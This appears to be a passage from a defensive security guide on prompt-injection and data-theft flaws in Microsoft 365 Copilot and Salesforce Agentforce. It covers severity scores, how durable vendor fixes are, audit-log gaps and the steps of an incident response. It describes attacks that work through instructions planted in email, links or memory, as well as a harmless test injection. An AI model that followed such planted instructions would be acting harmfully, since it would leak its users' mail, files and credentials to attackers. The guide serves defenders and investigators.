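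The word "critical" comes from a separate scale that Microsoft uses for its own security updates. The CoSnitch advisory gives a rating on both scales, "Critical" on Microsoft's and "High" for the CVSS score of 8.8. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* confuses the two scales by reporting that Microsoft rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical".

The SearchLeak advisory contains a third number, a "temporal" score of 5.7. It is lower than 6.5 because a fix existed and Microsoft knew of no working exploit code. A security team that imports scores automatically should check which number its software uses.

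CoSnitch also needed one click but scored 2.3 points higher than SearchLeak, because Microsoft judged that it could alter data and disrupt the service as well.

Once a vendor has fixed a cloud flaw, customers have no update to install, so they don't need the flaw's severity score to decide how soon to patch. The score's entry for user interaction can still guide an investigation. Investigators should first compare it with the researcher's account, because the two differed for Copirate 365. If the victim had to act, they should look for links the victim opened. Otherwise, they should look at all the outside text the assistant could have retrieved, including unread mail.

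### Four kinds of vendor response

A vendor can respond to a report by blocking the attack the researcher sent, closing the route it used, changing a default setting, or declaring that the product works as intended. Vendors and journalists may call any of the first three a fix, but some of these fixes last longer than others.

#### Blocking the reported pattern

After Zenity's attack on a copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent, Microsoft seems to have mainly added a classifier. This kind of fix is the least likely to last, because attackers can reword an email until it gets past the classifier. n8n's successive patches had a similar weakness.

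After EchoLeak, Zenity Labs observed that the same techniques still worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot almost a year after they were disclosed. Zenity sells a competing kind of protection, but ReLeak later supported its observation.

If a vendor's statement mentions improved detection or filtering, the fix may be of this kind. A customer can also run a harmless test by emailing a test account an instruction to end any summary with an invented word, and repeating this with different wordings. If Copilot follows only some of them, the protection depends on the wording. If it ignores them all, the customer has learned little, because a determined attacker would try many more.

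#### Closing a route

After ForcedLeak, Salesforce closed one route by limiting Agentforce to links the customer had approved. This rule applies however the attacker words the planted text, so it should last longer than a filter. Attackers can still use other routes, as PipeLeak and SalesBleed showed.

Closing a route often causes a change that legitimate users can see, such as broken links. If the fix is a rule that blocks unapproved sites, a customer can check it by repeating the earlier image test with an unapproved site. The customer should also ask whether the rule covers every part of the product that can contact an outside address. Microsoft's repairs after SearchLeak, for example, left another route open through Bing.

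#### Changing a default

After PipeLeak, Salesforce made Agentforce ask for confirmation before email actions unless the customer turns this off. Administrators can usually verify a changed default easily because they can see the setting, but they should check existing agents as well as a new one.

The protection lasts until someone changes the setting. A sales manager who finds the prompts annoying may ask for an exception, so the company should record who can approve one. It should also check the setting after each product update.

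#### Declaring the behaviour intended

ServiceNow issued no patch when AppOmni showed that a weak agent could recruit a stronger one. A vendor that responds this way may only revise its documentation, so the behaviour will continue until the customer changes the settings or the vendor changes its mind. Such cases usually get no CVE number, so someone at the company should also read researchers' posts about the products it uses.

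#### When the vendor does not explain

Sometimes outsiders can't tell which response a vendor chose. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft didn't explain how it fixed CoSnitch, and speculates that the company told Copilot not to discuss its safeguards. That alone would have been a poor fix, because a link could still have run a prompt automatically.

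The customer can ask the vendor what would stop the same attack if the attacker reworded the text. If the vendor names a fixed rule, such as a block on all outside images, it has probably closed one route of attack. If the vendor can only describe better detection, the customer should assume that someone will get past it, and should reduce what the assistant can reach.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

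Microsoft entered "No" in the SearchLeak advisory's field for whether anyone had exploited the flaw. The advisory's only revision is dated 4 June, so the entry reflects what Microsoft knew before Varonis described the attack publicly. Microsoft may have searched complete logs for traces of the attack, searched only recent ones, or simply received no reports of victims, but the entry doesn't show which.

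A statement from the security firm that found a flaw is usually weaker, because the firm sees only its own customers' systems and whatever others share with it. Cato said it knew of no customers harmed through ReLeak, as Antipov also reports. Such statements can become stronger when people repeat them. Faisal attributes this one to Cato in the body of the article, but the summary at the top says that, according to Microsoft, no customers were affected.

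Microsoft did make the stronger claim about EchoLeak when it told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. It may have had good grounds, since any stolen data would have passed through a Teams service on its own servers. But in its statement, Microsoft didn't explain how it checked or how far back its records went, so customers have to take the claim on trust.

A lack of alerts on the customer's side is also weak evidence that no earlier misuse occurred. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the data theft in Reprompt got past endpoint security, the software that watches employees' computers for attacks.

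In the CoSnitch advisory, Microsoft separately credits one of its own employees, a researcher listed without an employer, and a researcher at Varonis. It doesn't state whether each found the whole attack, or when they found it. If several people found the flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too.

When a vendor says it has no evidence of misuse, a customer can ask which logs it searched, which dates they covered, and whether the attack would have left a trace in them. The customer should also ask whether the vendor would have notified affected customers individually. If the vendor won't answer, the customer should take "no evidence" to mean only that nobody has reported misuse.

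### What the audit records show

Administrators can search Microsoft 365's audit log for records of Copilot conversations through Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. An entry normally shows the user, the time, the application and the files or other items Copilot used. It doesn't include the text of the conversation, which investigators have to retrieve separately from stored user data.

Audit entries last 180 days by default under standard licences. Unless it had paid for longer storage or exported the entries, a company that first read about ReLeak on 3 December 2026 could have looked back only to 6 June, and the flaws may have existed before then.

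Records for custom agents can disappear sooner. By default, Copilot Studio deletes conversation transcripts after 30 days. When Capsule published ShareLeak on 15 April 2026, the oldest transcripts kept by default were from mid-March, two months after the fix. A company that hadn't exported its transcripts would have had none from the period when the attack worked. The agent's emails might still have been in Outlook, where investigators could look for customer records sent to unfamiliar addresses.

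#### Known gaps

A log can also be missing entries, as in the case heise online reported, and fixing the fault does not restore them.

An administrator can check for this problem by creating a test file, asking Copilot about it in several ordinary ways, and comparing the requests with the log. The test should cover each application, since Copilot may log activity differently in Word than in Outlook. Entries can take time to appear, so the administrator should wait a day before concluding that one is missing.

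Agents' actions and changes to Copilot's memory can also be hard to trace, as earlier cases showed. The company's audit log doesn't cover an employee's personal Copilot account, so after a flaw like CoSnitch, investigators would need the employee's cooperation to examine that account.

### What to do after a suspected leak

Suppose the purchasing company learns of ReLeak and wants to know whether anyone used it against the manager. The steps below also apply to other assistants, although the records differ.

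1. **Save the records.** Someone should export the audit entries, conversation text, agent transcripts and web filter logs before they expire. The company should also place a hold on the manager's mailbox and files, which stops anyone from permanently deleting them.
2. **Stop the activity without destroying evidence.** For a custom agent, the administrator can turn off its triggers and disconnect its tools, but should keep a copy of its instructions, settings and skills. If the vendor has not yet fixed the flaw, the company can suspend Copilot for the users at risk.
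3. **Set the period to search.** It starts when the company turned on the affected feature and ends with the vendor's fix. The ReLeak flaws have different end dates, so a search that stopped at the first fix in September would miss almost two months of the image route.
4. **Find the text that got in.** Investigators should search unread messages too and, in a case like SearchLeak, look for links to Copilot that contain a prompt. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that filters may miss these because they lead to a Microsoft domain. Investigators should keep the original message, since a screenshot can lose hidden text, and search other mailboxes for similar ones.
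5. **Estimate what left.** A recorded outgoing address may contain the stolen data itself. Without one, the files listed in the log show what Copilot used, but some entries may be missing. The upper limit is everything the manager's account could open.
6. **Replace exposed credentials.** Mail often contains passwords, keys and links that give access to files. The company should change or revoke any that Copilot could have retrieved, starting with those for the most important systems.
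7. **Inspect the assistant's memory.** A planted entry can outlast a password change. In the consumer version of Copilot, the technology site Notebookcheck explains, the account button in the sidebar leads to a list of entries, which the user can delete individually or all at once. UNU, the United Nations University, considers manual review the only reliable way to clear them. Investigators should copy the list first, because a planted entry may show what the attacker wanted.
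8. **Ask the vendor for its records.** The request should include the affected account, the times of the suspicious conversations and the CVE number. This matters most for the file and code interpreter routes, where the data left from Microsoft's servers. The company should ask Microsoft to preserve those records even if it won't share them immediately.

The company's lawyers should join the investigation at the start. Under the EU's data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and a vendor may take longer than that to search its logs. So the lawyers may have to decide whether to notify based on what data the manager's account could open, before anyone can establish what data was taken.
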